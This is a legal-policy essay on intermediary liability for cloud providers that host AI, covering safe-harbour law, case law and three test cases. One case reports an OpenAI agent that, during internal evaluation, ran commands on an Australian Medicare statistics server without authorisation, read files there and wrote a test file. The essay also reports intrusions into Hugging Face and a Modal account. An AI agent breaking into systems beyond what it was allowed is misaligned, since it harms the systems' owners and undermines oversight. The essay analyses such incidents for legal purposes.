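# Intermediary liability and cloud hosts: should those who supply computing power answer for the AI services they run?

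## Cloud services for AI and the ways a supplier can be made to answer

Intermediary liability law determines when a company must answer for what other people do with its service. Intermediaries, such as telephone companies, web hosts and video sites, carry, store or help to deliver material or activity that originates with someone else. Since the 1990s, legislatures in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere have shielded them from many claims over their users' material through safe-harbour statutes, whose conditions differ by country and type of service. Those lawmakers had web pages, messages and copied songs in mind. Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, storage and software over the internet, now also supply the processing power (compute) that other firms use to train and run AI models. It is an open question how much of the old protection should cover that business.

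The least demanding proposals would make a cloud provider liable for harm only if it intended it. Others would require the provider to act once someone reports abuse, or to identify its customers and tell the government about some of them. The most demanding would make it pay damages whenever it failed to take reasonable care. Much depends on what the provider sells, because a company that rents out a bare machine knows and controls far less than one that runs the model itself.

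### From the chip to the user

The supply chain starts with firms such as Nvidia, which design specialised processors for AI, and the few manufacturers able to make them. A cloud provider buys these chips by the tens of thousands, installs them in data centres with power and cooling, and sells access to them. A model developer rents that capacity to train a model, which means adjusting its parameters (internal numbers) using a large body of data, and later to run the finished model. An application maker then builds a product around the model, such as a tutoring site or a photo editor. When a user types a request, the application sends it to the model, which runs on a machine in a data centre.

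Each firm in the chain usually has a contract only with the parties directly before and after it. The cloud provider has its customer's name and payment details, but it does not know the users of that customer's app or the people those users may hurt.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that governments should enlist cloud providers to help regulate the most advanced AI because of their place in the supply chain. Training a large model currently requires chips that are physically close together, so it happens in large facilities, most of which belong to a small number of companies. One provider typically serves several AI firms. Providers can also use the size of an order to identify the few customers who could be building frontier AI, without examining the rest.

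Some companies operate in several parts of the AI supply chain. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells applications. Heim and colleagues also point to close partnerships, such as OpenAI's with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google, and they insist that a firm should not escape oversight by labelling its use of its own machines "internal". A company that trains a model in its own data centre and offers it to the public has no cloud customer to whom it could shift liability.

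### Rented servers, managed models and finished products

With rented servers, which the law often calls "infrastructure as a service", the customer gets a machine and installs its own software on it. The customer also chooses the model, which it may have trained itself or downloaded as an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can copy and run. Users' requests go to the customer's software. The host can see that the machine is busy and how much compute the customer has used, since it bills for that, but it cannot ordinarily read the requests. It might in principle inspect the machine's disk or memory, but contracts, privacy law and encryption make that difficult. Heim and colleagues accept that a provider could not check something as specific as the training data without direct access to the customer's code and data. The host can shut down the machine or close the account, but only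 the customer can disable one feature or bar one user.

In a managed model service, such as Amazon's Bedrock, the cloud provider runs the model itself and customers send requests to it. The provider decides which models to offer, and the customer chooses among them. Requests pass through the provider's own software, which has to process them in readable form, but whether the provider stores them and whether its employees may look at them depend on the contract and the settings. The provider can refuse a single request, withdraw a model or cut off one customer. It usually does not know who the end user is, because it receives the text of a request from the customer's application, often with nothing to show who typed it or why.

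When a cloud company sells its own AI product, such as Google's Gemini app, it chooses the model and writes the instructions that govern it. It holds the users' accounts and can read their requests, within the limits of its privacy promises. It can switch off one user, one function or the whole product. Such a company is hard to describe as an intermediary, because it selected, configured and put on sale the system that produces the output.

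These services overlap. A customer may upload its own model to a managed service, so that the customer chooses the model and the provider runs it. Heim and colleagues limit their proposals to services that give customers enough freedom over the hardware to define their own use. They leave out ready-made models, but add that the same measures could help if a government wanted to regulate those too. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each sell all three kinds of service, so a rule for "cloud providers" as a class would apply to the same company in roles where its knowledge and control are very different.

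Much of the existing case law concerns intermediaries other than cloud providers. An internet access provider only transmits data, so it is legally a "mere conduit". It has no control over the model and sees mostly encrypted traffic. It can disconnect a subscriber or block an address, but the model keeps running for everyone else. A content delivery network, such as Cloudflare, keeps copies of a website's pages close to its visitors and absorbs attacks on the site, often decrypting traffic to do so. If it drops a customer, the site may become slower and easier to attack, but the server behind it keeps running. A model repository, such as Hugging Face, stores models for others to download. Its staff can remove a file, but they cannot see the requests people send to downloaded copies or recall those copies.

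### Forms of liability

A company can be directly liable for its own wrong, or secondarily liable for somebody else's because it helped, had control or profited. Legal systems disagree about how much help is enough and what the helper must have known or wanted. They agree that secondary liability requires a primary wrong, so a host cannot be secondarily liable for assisting a customer who did nothing unlawful.

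Liability rules also differ in whether the defendant must have been at fault. In negligence, the injured person has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company in its position would have taken, and that this failure caused the harm. A host that took reasonable care therefore pays nothing, however serious the injury. Under strict liability, a host whose activity caused the harm has to pay even if it took every sensible precaution.

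These distinctions are independent of each other, which causes a good deal of confusion. A claim that a host carelessly supplied a plainly dangerous customer is direct, because it alleges the host's own negligence, even though the customer did the damage. By contrast, an employer who must pay for an employee's careless driving is secondarily and strictly liable, because the employee was at fault and the employer must pay however well it supervised.

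Immunity blocks claims that might otherwise succeed. Full immunity does this whatever the host knew and however it responded. A conditional safe harbour protects the host only while it meets certain conditions, commonly that it removes material after a valid complaint, a procedure called notice and takedown. If the host loses that protection, the claimant must still prove direct or secondary liability.

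A regulatory duty belongs to public law. Legislators order companies to do something, and an authority fines those that fail. Heim and colleagues offer airlines as a precedent, since regulators require them to keep passenger records, verify identities and in some circumstances refuse boarding. An airline that skips the identity check has broken the rule even if no one is harmed, and any fine goes to the state. Some statutes also let injured people sue over the breach. A purely regulatory duty does not, so a person harmed by a cloud host's customer gets nothing from the host.

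If a customer's app on a rented server unlawfully costs a stranger $10,000 after the host ignored a clear warning about the app, the amount the host owes depends on which liability rule applies.

| Rule | What the host pays |
|---|---|
| Full immunity | Nothing |
| Conditional safe harbour | Nothing so far. The host has probably lost its protection, and the stranger must now prove a ground of liability |
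| Secondary liability | $10,000, if supplying the server after such a warning meets the local test for help and knowledge |
| Negligence | $10,000, if the host owed the stranger a duty of care and a reasonable host would have acted on the warning and prevented the loss |
| Strict liability | $10,000, warning or no warning, if the court accepts that the hosting caused the loss |
| Regulatory duty | A fine to the state, if a statute required action on warnings. The stranger still bears the $10,000 |

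### Three cases

#### The image app

A "nudify" app takes an ordinary photograph of a real person and returns a sexual image of them. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) is the most detailed survey of the trade. It found 181 websites offering such tools in March 2026, which together had more than 40 million unique visitors a month. Makers of these tools typically start from general-purpose image models that anyone can download, such as Stable Diffusion or Flux. Users can then adapt a model to reproduce a particular person's face or body from a handful of photographs, and public marketplaces host the adapted models. Researchers have counted nearly 35,000 such models of real people since late 2022.

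The operators are hard to find. Registration records concealed the owner of 144 of the 181 domains. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue identified 14 companies, none of which had registered only in a jurisdiction with transparent ownership. The company behind one of the busiest sites was registered in England and Belize, and its terms of service were under Estonian law. It used separate entities to collect the money and provide the service.

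Their suppliers are much easier to name. Of the sites, 104 used Cloudflare and another 28 used Vercel, a company that hosts the visible part of websites. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* examined source code from an earlier, smaller sample and concluded that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of 85 sites. Both counts concern the delivery of web pages. The image model may run on different machines, and neither count identifies who supplies them. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue does not suggest that the infrastructure companies knew what their services were supporting.

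Suppose the operator of such an app runs its model on rented servers. A woman finds a sexual image of herself that the app produced, and she cannot trace the operator. What does the host owe her, and does that change once she tells the host about the app?

#### The training run

A recently founded company orders several months' use of tens of thousands of AI chips and pays on time. Its shareholders are other companies, in places that do not publish ownership, so the host knows the customer's name and bank account but not its beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. The host could hardly overlook the order, since Heim and colleagues estimate that workloads on the scale that concerns them cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

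When a customer asks a cloud host for computing power to train a model, no one has yet been injured and there is no unlawful material to report, so rules that depend on a lawsuit or a notice do not apply. The model might turn out to be a good translator, or its owner might be a government under sanctions that wants help with cyberattacks. The question is whether the host, like a bank under know-your-customer rules, must find out who is behind the customer before it supplies the machines, and whether it must tell the authorities what it learns or fails to learn.

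#### The agent in the Medicare portal

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching the web or running code, with little or no human direction. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) reports that the company's models gained unauthorised access to Australian government websites in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the fullest chronology, based on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

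Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was working on a research task about medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After trying and failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes the episode as the first known hack of a government website by an AI agent.

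Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor. He said the agent had obtained aggregated statistics and the system had not been compromised in any way. His description of the data fits OpenAI's account, but his claim that the system was not compromised is hard to reconcile with it, since an outsider who can run instructions on a server and write a file there has compromised it in the ordinary sense, even if little damage follows.

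OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. The company notified the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the event, by writing to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company later conceded it should have told the government in mid-August, and that the breaches also affected the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and the Victorian Department of Health.

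Information Age's chronology does not show whose machines ran the agent, so the case is a test for hosts only if we assume that the developer rented them from a cloud provider. The host's customer would then be a famous company with no reason to hide its identity, which took weeks to discover the intrusion in its own records. Secondary liability depends on whether anyone broke the law, which is uncertain, and Xinhua reports that Marles left that question to a government taskforce. Cloud platforms can also be targets. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that before OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they got into a customer's account on the cloud platform Modal. What, if anything, does a host owe an outsider when a customer's software breaks into the outsider's system without the customer ordering or noticing it?

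## Safe-harbour law for conduits, caches and hosts, and where cloud providers fall under it

A cloud host sued over the image app or the Medicare break-in would first look for a safe harbour. The main safe harbours, which date from 1996 to 2000, protect a company only from liability for material that came from someone else, and that condition is hard to apply to AI.

### Two lawsuits of 1995

Older defamation law treated publishers and distributors differently. A newspaper was liable for a libel on its letters page because an editor had chosen to print it, while a bookshop was liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what was in the book. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court had to decide which rule applied to an online service. An anonymous user had written on a Prodigy message board that Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage, had committed fraud in a share offering. Prodigy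 advertised itself as a service for families, screened messages for offensive words and had "board leaders" who could delete posts. The court considered this editorial control and treated Prodigy as the publisher. CompuServe, a competitor that did not review what it carried, had won a similar case four years earlier, so online services apparently faced the least legal risk if they did not moderate at all.

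*Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995) raised the same difficulty in copyright. Dennis Erlich, a Scientology minister turned critic, posted writings by the movement's founder to an online discussion group. He used a small bulletin board that connected to the internet through Netcom, a large access provider. The copyright holders complained to both companies. Netcom refused to act, saying that it could not screen messages in advance and could not shut Erlich out without disconnecting the bulletin board's hundreds of other users.

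The court held that Netcom had not itself infringed, because its computers made the copies automatically and the company had done nothing to cause these particular copies. But it might be secondarily liable if, after the complaint, it knew or should have known of the infringement and could have prevented further damage. Netcom's position was close to that of a company renting out servers today, which can also cut off only its own customer.

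### Section 230

Congress overturned the Prodigy result in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Its heading in the U.S. Code, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, reflects the worry about moderation. One paragraph protects a service that removes material in good faith, even if the material is lawful. The more important paragraph protects a service for what it leaves up. To qualify, a defendant must provide an "interactive computer service", the claim must treat it as "the publisher or speaker" of some information, and that information must come from "another information content provider". The paragraph does not set out a notice procedure or mention the defendant's knowledge.

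*Zeran v. America Online* (1997) settled what that silence meant. Days after the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone posted an advertisement on AOL for T-shirts with jokes about the attack. It gave the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with it. Strangers rang him with threats, at the worst point about every two minutes. AOL took the advertisement down after he complained, but new ones appeared. Zeran sued AOL for responding too slowly, arguing that his complaints had at least made it a distributor that knew about the advertisements.

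The federal appeals court rejected this. It treated distributor liability as a form of publisher liability, which Section 230 barred. It also reasoned that if every complaint could create liability, a service would have to investigate each one immediately or delete whatever anyone objected to. Other courts followed, so a warning to the host makes no difference under Section 230 when the claim is for publishing someone else's words.

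Congress left several kinds of law outside the shield. Prosecutors can still enforce any federal criminal statute, including those on the sexual exploitation of children. Intellectual property law is also unaffected, so copyright has its own safe harbour. Appeals courts disagree about whether this exception covers state laws that protect a person's likeness. The Ninth Circuit limited it to federal law in *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), but the Third Circuit read it more broadly in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). This might matter to the woman in the image-app case, since a claim over her likeness could survive in one part of the country and fail in another. In 2018 Congress added an exception for sex trafficking, which expressly preserves certain civil suits by victims and some state prosecutions. The effects of that exception are still disputed.

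The statute does not mention cloud computing, which hardly existed in 1996, but it defines an interactive computer service to include any information service or system that "provides or enables computer access by multiple users to a computer server". A company that rents out servers seems to fit this definition easily, as does one that runs a chatbot. Disputes over cloud services are therefore likely to depend on the nature of the claim and the origin of the information.

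If the woman sues the host for making the app's images available, she is treating it as a publisher, and *Zeran* probably defeats her claim even if she had warned the host. Section 230 probably gives the host no defence against a claim by the Medicare agency, whose server the agent ran commands on. That claim would be that the host carelessly supplied the machine used in the intrusion, which has little to do with publishing. Section 230 also would not prevent Congress from requiring identity checks before a training run, but a state that tried to do the same would have to show that its law was consistent with Section 230.

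### Section 512

Congress addressed online providers' liability for copyright infringement in 1998, in section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* describes this as a "grand bargain" in which internet companies escape most liability for their customers' infringements in return for cooperating with copyright owners.

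Section 512 of the U.S. Code's *Copyrights* title protects four functions: transmitting material, caching it (keeping temporary copies to speed up delivery), storing it at a user's direction, and linking to it. Each function has its own conditions, and a company that performs several of them has to qualify for each separately.

For a conduit to qualify for safe harbour, somebody else must start the transmission, the process must be automatic, and the company must not choose the material, pick the recipients or alter the content. It need not respond to notices about what passes through. A cache must likewise leave the material unaltered. It must also follow the original site's rules on updating and access, and remove a copy on notice once the original has been removed or a court has ordered its removal.

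A storage host loses protection if it does not remove material promptly once it knows the material is infringing or is aware of facts that make infringement apparent. It also loses protection if it profits directly from infringing activity that it has the right and ability to control. The host must register an agent to receive complaints, and it must act promptly on valid ones.

If a photographer finds her pictures on a website that a host stores for a customer, her notice to the host must identify the pictures and give enough information to locate them. She must also sign it, provide contact details, declare a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, and confirm under penalty of perjury that she is authorised to act for the copyright owner. A seriously incomplete notice does not count as evidence of what the host knew. But if the notice identifies the work, the material and the sender,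 the host must try to get the missing information before disregarding the notice.

The host then removes the pictures and tells its customer. The customer can send a counter-notice stating, under penalty of perjury, that the removal was a mistake and consenting to the jurisdiction of a federal court. The host forwards this to the photographer and restores the pictures 10 to 14 business days after receiving it, unless she has gone to court to stop the customer. If the host follows these steps, it is protected against claims from both the photographer and the customer. Anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice or counter-notice is liable for the resulting losses.

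Every protected company must also have, and reasonably implement, a policy of terminating the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". It does not have to monitor its service or look for infringement to keep its protection. A company that loses the safe harbour can still defend itself on the merits, and *Cox v. Sony*, the Supreme Court's case on an access provider whose subscribers copied music, is important to that defence.

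The definition of a service provider covers online services generally and the operators of their facilities, so cloud hosts qualify for the storage protection. That protection is for infringement "by reason of the storage" of material, so it works well for files a customer keeps on a rented disk but less well for a running model. If a customer's model writes out a chapter of a novel, the infringing copy comes from a computation. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), an appeals court extended the protection to automatic conversion and playback of uploaded videos. A host could cite that ruling, although YouTube's software only reformatted videos that users had supplied.

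Removal is awkward too, because the host, like Netcom, may have to cut off everything to stop one output. Section 512 also covers only copyright. The woman in the image-app case could try to use it if she took the original photograph herself and so owned the rights, but not if her only complaint is about what the app did to her.

### The European exemptions

The European Union adopted a single scheme for all kinds of unlawful content. Its e-Commerce Directive of 2000 protected mere conduits, caches and hosts, and barred governments from imposing any general duty to monitor. The Digital Services Act of 2022 kept and clarified those rules. The Council of the European Union's text of the Act applies the exemptions to any type of liability for any type of illegal content. As with other safe harbours, losing an exemption does not in itself make a host liable.

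Article 4 protects a conduit that does not start the transmission, select the receiver, or select or alter the information. Article 5 does the same for temporary copies, with conditions like those in American copyright law. Article 6 protects a host from liability for information stored at a customer's request, provided it has no actual knowledge of illegal activity or content, or acts quickly once it does. For damages claims, the host must also act quickly once it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. General knowledge that some customers break the law does not trigger the duty to act. A notice counts as knowledge if it is precise and well supported enough for a diligent business to identify the illegal content, and the Act has a separate complaint procedure for sending one.

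Article 7 deals with the problem in *Prodigy* by ensuring that a company does not lose its exemption merely because it investigates in good faith. Article 8 keeps the ban on general monitoring duties. Courts and authorities can still order an exempt company to end or prevent an infringement, so a host may have to switch something off even if it owes no damages.

#### Active and passive hosts

The Court of Justice of the European Union added a condition in *Google France* (2010). Sellers of imitation Louis Vuitton goods had bought the brand's name as a keyword so that their advertisements appeared beside search results for it. The Court ruled that Google could use the hosting exemption if its role was neutral, meaning technical, automatic and passive, so that it had neither knowledge nor control of the data it stored. Taking payment and matching keywords to searches did not by themselves make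 Google's role active, but helping to write an advertisement might.

*L'Oréal v eBay* (2011) applied the test to a marketplace. eBay would be active if it helped sellers improve the presentation of their offers or promoted those offers. Even a neutral marketplace would lose the exemption if it was aware of facts from which a diligent business should have recognised the illegality. The Digital Services Act keeps both ideas. It also denies the exemption to a company that deliberately collaborates with a customer in illegal activity, though offering encryption does not by itself count as collaboration.

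A cloud host that merely keeps a customer's servers running should pass the test, since maintenance gives it little knowledge of what the software produces. If its engineers help the customer adapt an image model to undress people in photographs, the host has a much weaker case for protection, whatever the contract calls the service.

#### Cloud hosts in the Act

The Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that guide its interpretation, list cloud computing as an example of hosting and content delivery networks as an example of caching. The classification still depends on what a service technically does and must be decided case by case. A cloud service does not become an "online platform", a class with heavier duties, merely because it acts as infrastructure for someone else's app. Under another recital, requests should generally go to the company that can act against the specific illegal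 item with the least effect on lawful material. For the image app, that company is the operator, which cannot be found.

Under article 6, the host of the image app is probably exempt until the woman sends it a sufficiently specific complaint. After that, it must act or risk losing the exemption. Article 6 fits the agent case less well because it concerns liability for stored information. The host stored the agent's software, but the harm came from what the software did elsewhere, so a court could reasonably decide that the exemption doesn't cover a claim over the intrusion.

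#### Personal data after Russmedia

In December 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union limited the exemptions where personal data is involved. According to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), an unidentified person placed an advertisement in August 2018 on a Romanian marketplace owned by Russmedia. The advertisement falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. A first court awarded her €7,000, and a second ruled for Russmedia because it was merely a host.

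The Court of Justice held that Russmedia was a "controller" of the personal data in the advertisement. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. Russmedia therefore had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publication, verify that the advertiser was the person shown or had that person's explicit consent, and refuse any that failed this check unless another exception applied. It also had to take measures against copying. It could not rely on the hosting exemption to avoid these duties. The ruling is hard to reconcile with the spirit of a ban on general monitoring, since a marketplace can hardly identify the sensitive advertisements without checking them all.

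The ruling's reach is uncertain. Lorna Woods (2025), an emeritus professor at the University of Essex, notes that some commentators think it reshapes the duties of online operators, while others doubt that it applies more widely. The law firm Reed Smith expects the same result under article 6 of the Digital Services Act. But it observes that Russmedia had claimed unusually broad rights over its users' material, and that a platform with narrower terms might not be a controller. A commentary on LexBlog also treats controller status as crucial.

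That matters for cloud hosts because a company that rents out servers normally handles personal data on its customer's instructions, which makes it a "processor", with lesser duties. *Russmedia* should rarely apply to it. The provider of a managed model service can argue similarly, as long as it does not use customers' data for its own purposes, such as training. A company that runs its own chatbot decides what the product does with personal data, so it will find it much harder to avoid being a controller.

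### Whose words are they?

Suppose someone types only a teacher's name into an AI service, and the service returns a false statement that the teacher has a criminal conviction. A safe harbour applies only if someone other than the defendant provided that false information.

A host that rents servers to a customer running its own model can meet that condition, since the host supplied only a working machine. Section 230 defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. The customer seems to meet that definition even though no human composed the sentence, and the host does not. Under European law, the customer is the recipient of the hosting service and the sentence is the customer's information. The main doubt is whether a reply that the machine generates and sends out at once counts as "stored".

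The condition is much harder to assess for a managed model service. The cloud provider can argue that it only processed a request, since the user asked the question, the customer wrote the surrounding instructions, and the customer's app displayed the answer. If another developer built the model, the provider can name that developer as a further source. But neither the user nor the customer contributed the false conviction. It came from a model that the provider had selected and was running on its own system.

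American courts have a test that helps with part of this, which is whether a site contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit applied it to a flat-sharing site that made users answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children. The site lost protection for the answers because it was partly responsible for them, but kept it for what users wrote in an open comments box.

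By that standard, the result should depend on the request. A user who pastes in a libel about the teacher and asks for the spelling to be corrected has supplied the unlawful part, whereas the model supplies it if it invents the conviction. With a nudify app, the model adds the naked body, which makes the image harmful. A managed service that generated such images would have trouble calling itself a neutral tool, although it could fairly reply that it did not know who was in the photograph or whether she had agreed.

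European law reaches a similar result. Running a model is technical and automatic, which favours the provider under *Google France*. But the Act's recitals withhold the exemption from information that the intermediary itself provides, and such information does not become the customer's just because it is produced automatically. Filters that refuse certain requests are weak evidence of an active role, because article 7 protects good-faith efforts to detect and remove illegal content.

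A provider that sells its own chatbot can attribute the chatbot's statements to hardly anyone else, though it might point to the web pages the model learned from. The Regional Court of Munich faced a case of this kind over Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, which had falsely linked two publishing companies to scams. Glyn Moody reported on Techdirt, a technology policy blog, that the court issued a temporary injunction against Google and classed the overview as Google's own content. The model had confused the publishers with other companies and made connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. The ruling is preliminary and comes from one regional court, but its reasoning would apply to most statements that a chatbot invents.

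### Section 230 and AI in the courts and legislatures

American judges have said little about whether AI output is third-party information. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a law firm survey, found that the first generative AI cases mostly proceeded on theories that did not depend on Section 230. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case over a child's allegedly harmful conversations with a chatbot, a Florida federal court allowed claims based on the system's design and foreseeable risks to continue. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports that Character.AI's defence relied on the First Amendment's protection of speech. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), which concerned a false statement by ChatGPT, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI under ordinary defamation law, without relying on a safe harbour. The court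 cited OpenAI's warnings to users and its efforts to reduce errors.

Later disputes have followed the same pattern. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a Delaware judge let an activist sue Google over its Bard chatbot's false accusations of sexual assault, and held that ordinary defamation precedents governed the early stages of the case. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI, facing a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn.

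The companies are probably reticent partly because the two main defences are hard to reconcile. A developer that calls a chatbot's answers its own protected speech cannot easily also call them somebody else's information, although lawyers may plead both.

The nearest thing to a ruling on the point is *Bouck*, an advertising case. According to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), the court let claims go forward on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. The court was assuming the claimants' allegations to be true, and its decision does not bind other courts. In a non-binding remark at the Supreme Court's hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI which composes a poem or a polemic goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting content, the functions of the tools that Section 230 lists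 in its definitions.

Courts also disagree about whether the law protects algorithms that only recommend users' posts. Quinn Emanuel contrasts *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), where the Third Circuit treated a personalised feed as potentially the platform's own product, with *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), where a New York appeals court considered such recommendations protected editorial work. A court that accepts *Anderson* should readily deny protection for generated text. One that follows *Patterson* could still deny it, because a recommendation algorithm selects videos that already exist, whereas a model that invents a criminal conviction creates the false claim itself.

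Section 230 has become less useful even where it applies. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that it is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick objects on Techdirt that the statute's main value was getting bad cases dismissed as early as possible. For a small host, the cost of defending a case it would eventually win may matter more than the final judgment.

Congress has not settled the matter. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to clarify that AI companies have no immunity for content their systems generate, but Senator Ted Cruz objected and blocked it (Fortune, 2025). Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune that he expected courts to stretch Section 230 as far as possible and thought Hawley was trying to prevent that. The chatbot rulings since then give his prediction little support.

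States have passed their own laws against particular harms. Minnesota's law against nudification took effect on 1 August 2026, and xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, sued to block it. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), a federal judge refused a preliminary injunction on 4 September because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and the public interest strongly favoured the state. The law remains in force while the case continues, but the court has yet to decide whether it is valid.

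The Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that any First Amendment interest belongs to xAI's users, not to the company. That may help the state on free speech, but treating the images as the users' expression also makes xAI look more like an intermediary for someone else's material.

Another federal judge rejected X Corp's claim that Section 230 overrides Minnesota's separate ban on certain election deepfakes, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a California judge has declined to pause or transfer a proposed class action by women over sexual images that Grok generated.

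Nearly all these defendants built or operated the AI system in dispute. The rulings against them are of little help in judging a company that only rented out the machines, which has a much stronger claim to be an intermediary. In the table, "protected" means that the safe harbour probably applies if the provider meets the condition, and "unprotected" means only that the claimant may try to prove a ground of liability.

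| Regime | Protected function | Condition | Rented servers | Managed model service | Provider's own chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230 (US) | Providing an online service that carries another's information | The claim treats the provider as publisher or speaker, and no exception applies | Protected for what the customer's model publishes; probably unprotected for an agent's break-in | Uncertain; weakest where the model added the unlawful part | Probably unprotected for invented statements |
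| Section 512, transmission and caching (US, copyright only) | Passing material on, or copying it temporarily to speed delivery | No alteration of the material; a repeat-infringer policy; further rules for caches | Protected for network delivery, not for running the model | Same | Unprotected for output |
| Section 512, storage (US, copyright only) | Storing material at a user's direction | No knowledge, or prompt removal; no direct profit from infringement it can control; action on valid notices; a repeat-infringer policy | Protected for stored files; uncertain for generated copies | Protected for customers' stored files; doubtful for output | Protected at most for users' uploads |
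| Digital Services Act, articles 4 and 5 (EU) | Transmission and caching | No alteration of the information; further rules for caches | Protected for network delivery, not for running the model | Same | Unprotected for output |
| Digital Services Act, article 6 (EU) | Storing information at a customer's request | A neutral role; no specific knowledge, or prompt action; no escape from a controller's GDPR duties | Protected for the customer's content until specific notice; doubtful for an agent's break-in | Uncertain; depends on who provided the output | Probably unprotected for output |

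## The case for liability only when the provider intends the harm

One view is that, where no safe harbour applies, a company selling a general-purpose service should be liable for a customer's wrong only if it intended that wrong. Knowing about it or failing to stop it would not be enough. The U.S. Supreme Court made this the law for contributory copyright infringement in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026).

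People who hold this view argue that a cloud provider rents the same machines to hospitals, newspapers and swindlers, and cannot examine every use. Even if it did, it often could not tell whether a use was lawful, because that depends on facts that other people hold, such as whether a copy is licensed or whether the woman in a photograph consented. They conclude that the customer should be liable, because the customer knows those facts, or should, and chose to act.

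Supporters of an intent requirement also worry that liability based on knowledge alone would have no clear limit. Bloomberg Law's *High Court Should’ve Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* (2026) observes that the complaint against an internet provider would also apply to the electric company, since it makes infringement possible too. And a supplier that faces ruinous damages will drop any customer who attracts complaints, because losing the account costs far less than losing a lawsuit.

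### From the video recorder to Twitter

In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), two film studios sued the maker of the Betamax, the first home video recorder, because viewers were taping television programmes without permission. The Supreme Court borrowed a rule from patent law that someone who sells an ordinary product is not liable just because some buyers misuse it. The recorder only had to be capable of substantial noninfringing uses, and taping a programme to watch later was one. According to Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026), the justices first voted 5–4 against Sony, but Sandra Day O'Connor changed sides before the final decision.

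*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) concerned two companies that gave away file-sharing software. The software had lawful uses, but people mostly used it to copy music and films. A lower court thought the Betamax rule protected the companies. The Supreme Court disagreed, because that rule only stops courts from inferring a bad purpose from the sale of a dual-use product, and here there was other evidence of purpose. The companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service, had built no filters, and earned more from advertising as use of the software grew. The Court added that the lack of filters would not have been enough for liability on its own.

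Since *Gershwin v. Columbia Artists* (1971), the appeals courts had applied a broader rule, under which anyone who knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it was liable. A supplier could therefore become liable by carrying on as before after receiving a complaint.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Court considered the question outside copyright. The family of a man who died in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that lets victims of terrorism sue those who aid it. The group's supporters had used the platforms to recruit and raise money, and the companies had allegedly done too little to remove them. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because aiding and abetting requires conscious, culpable participation in a wrong in order to help it succeed, and the platforms had treated these users like any others. But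 it left open the possibility of a claim against a supplier that provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells something exceptionally dangerous.

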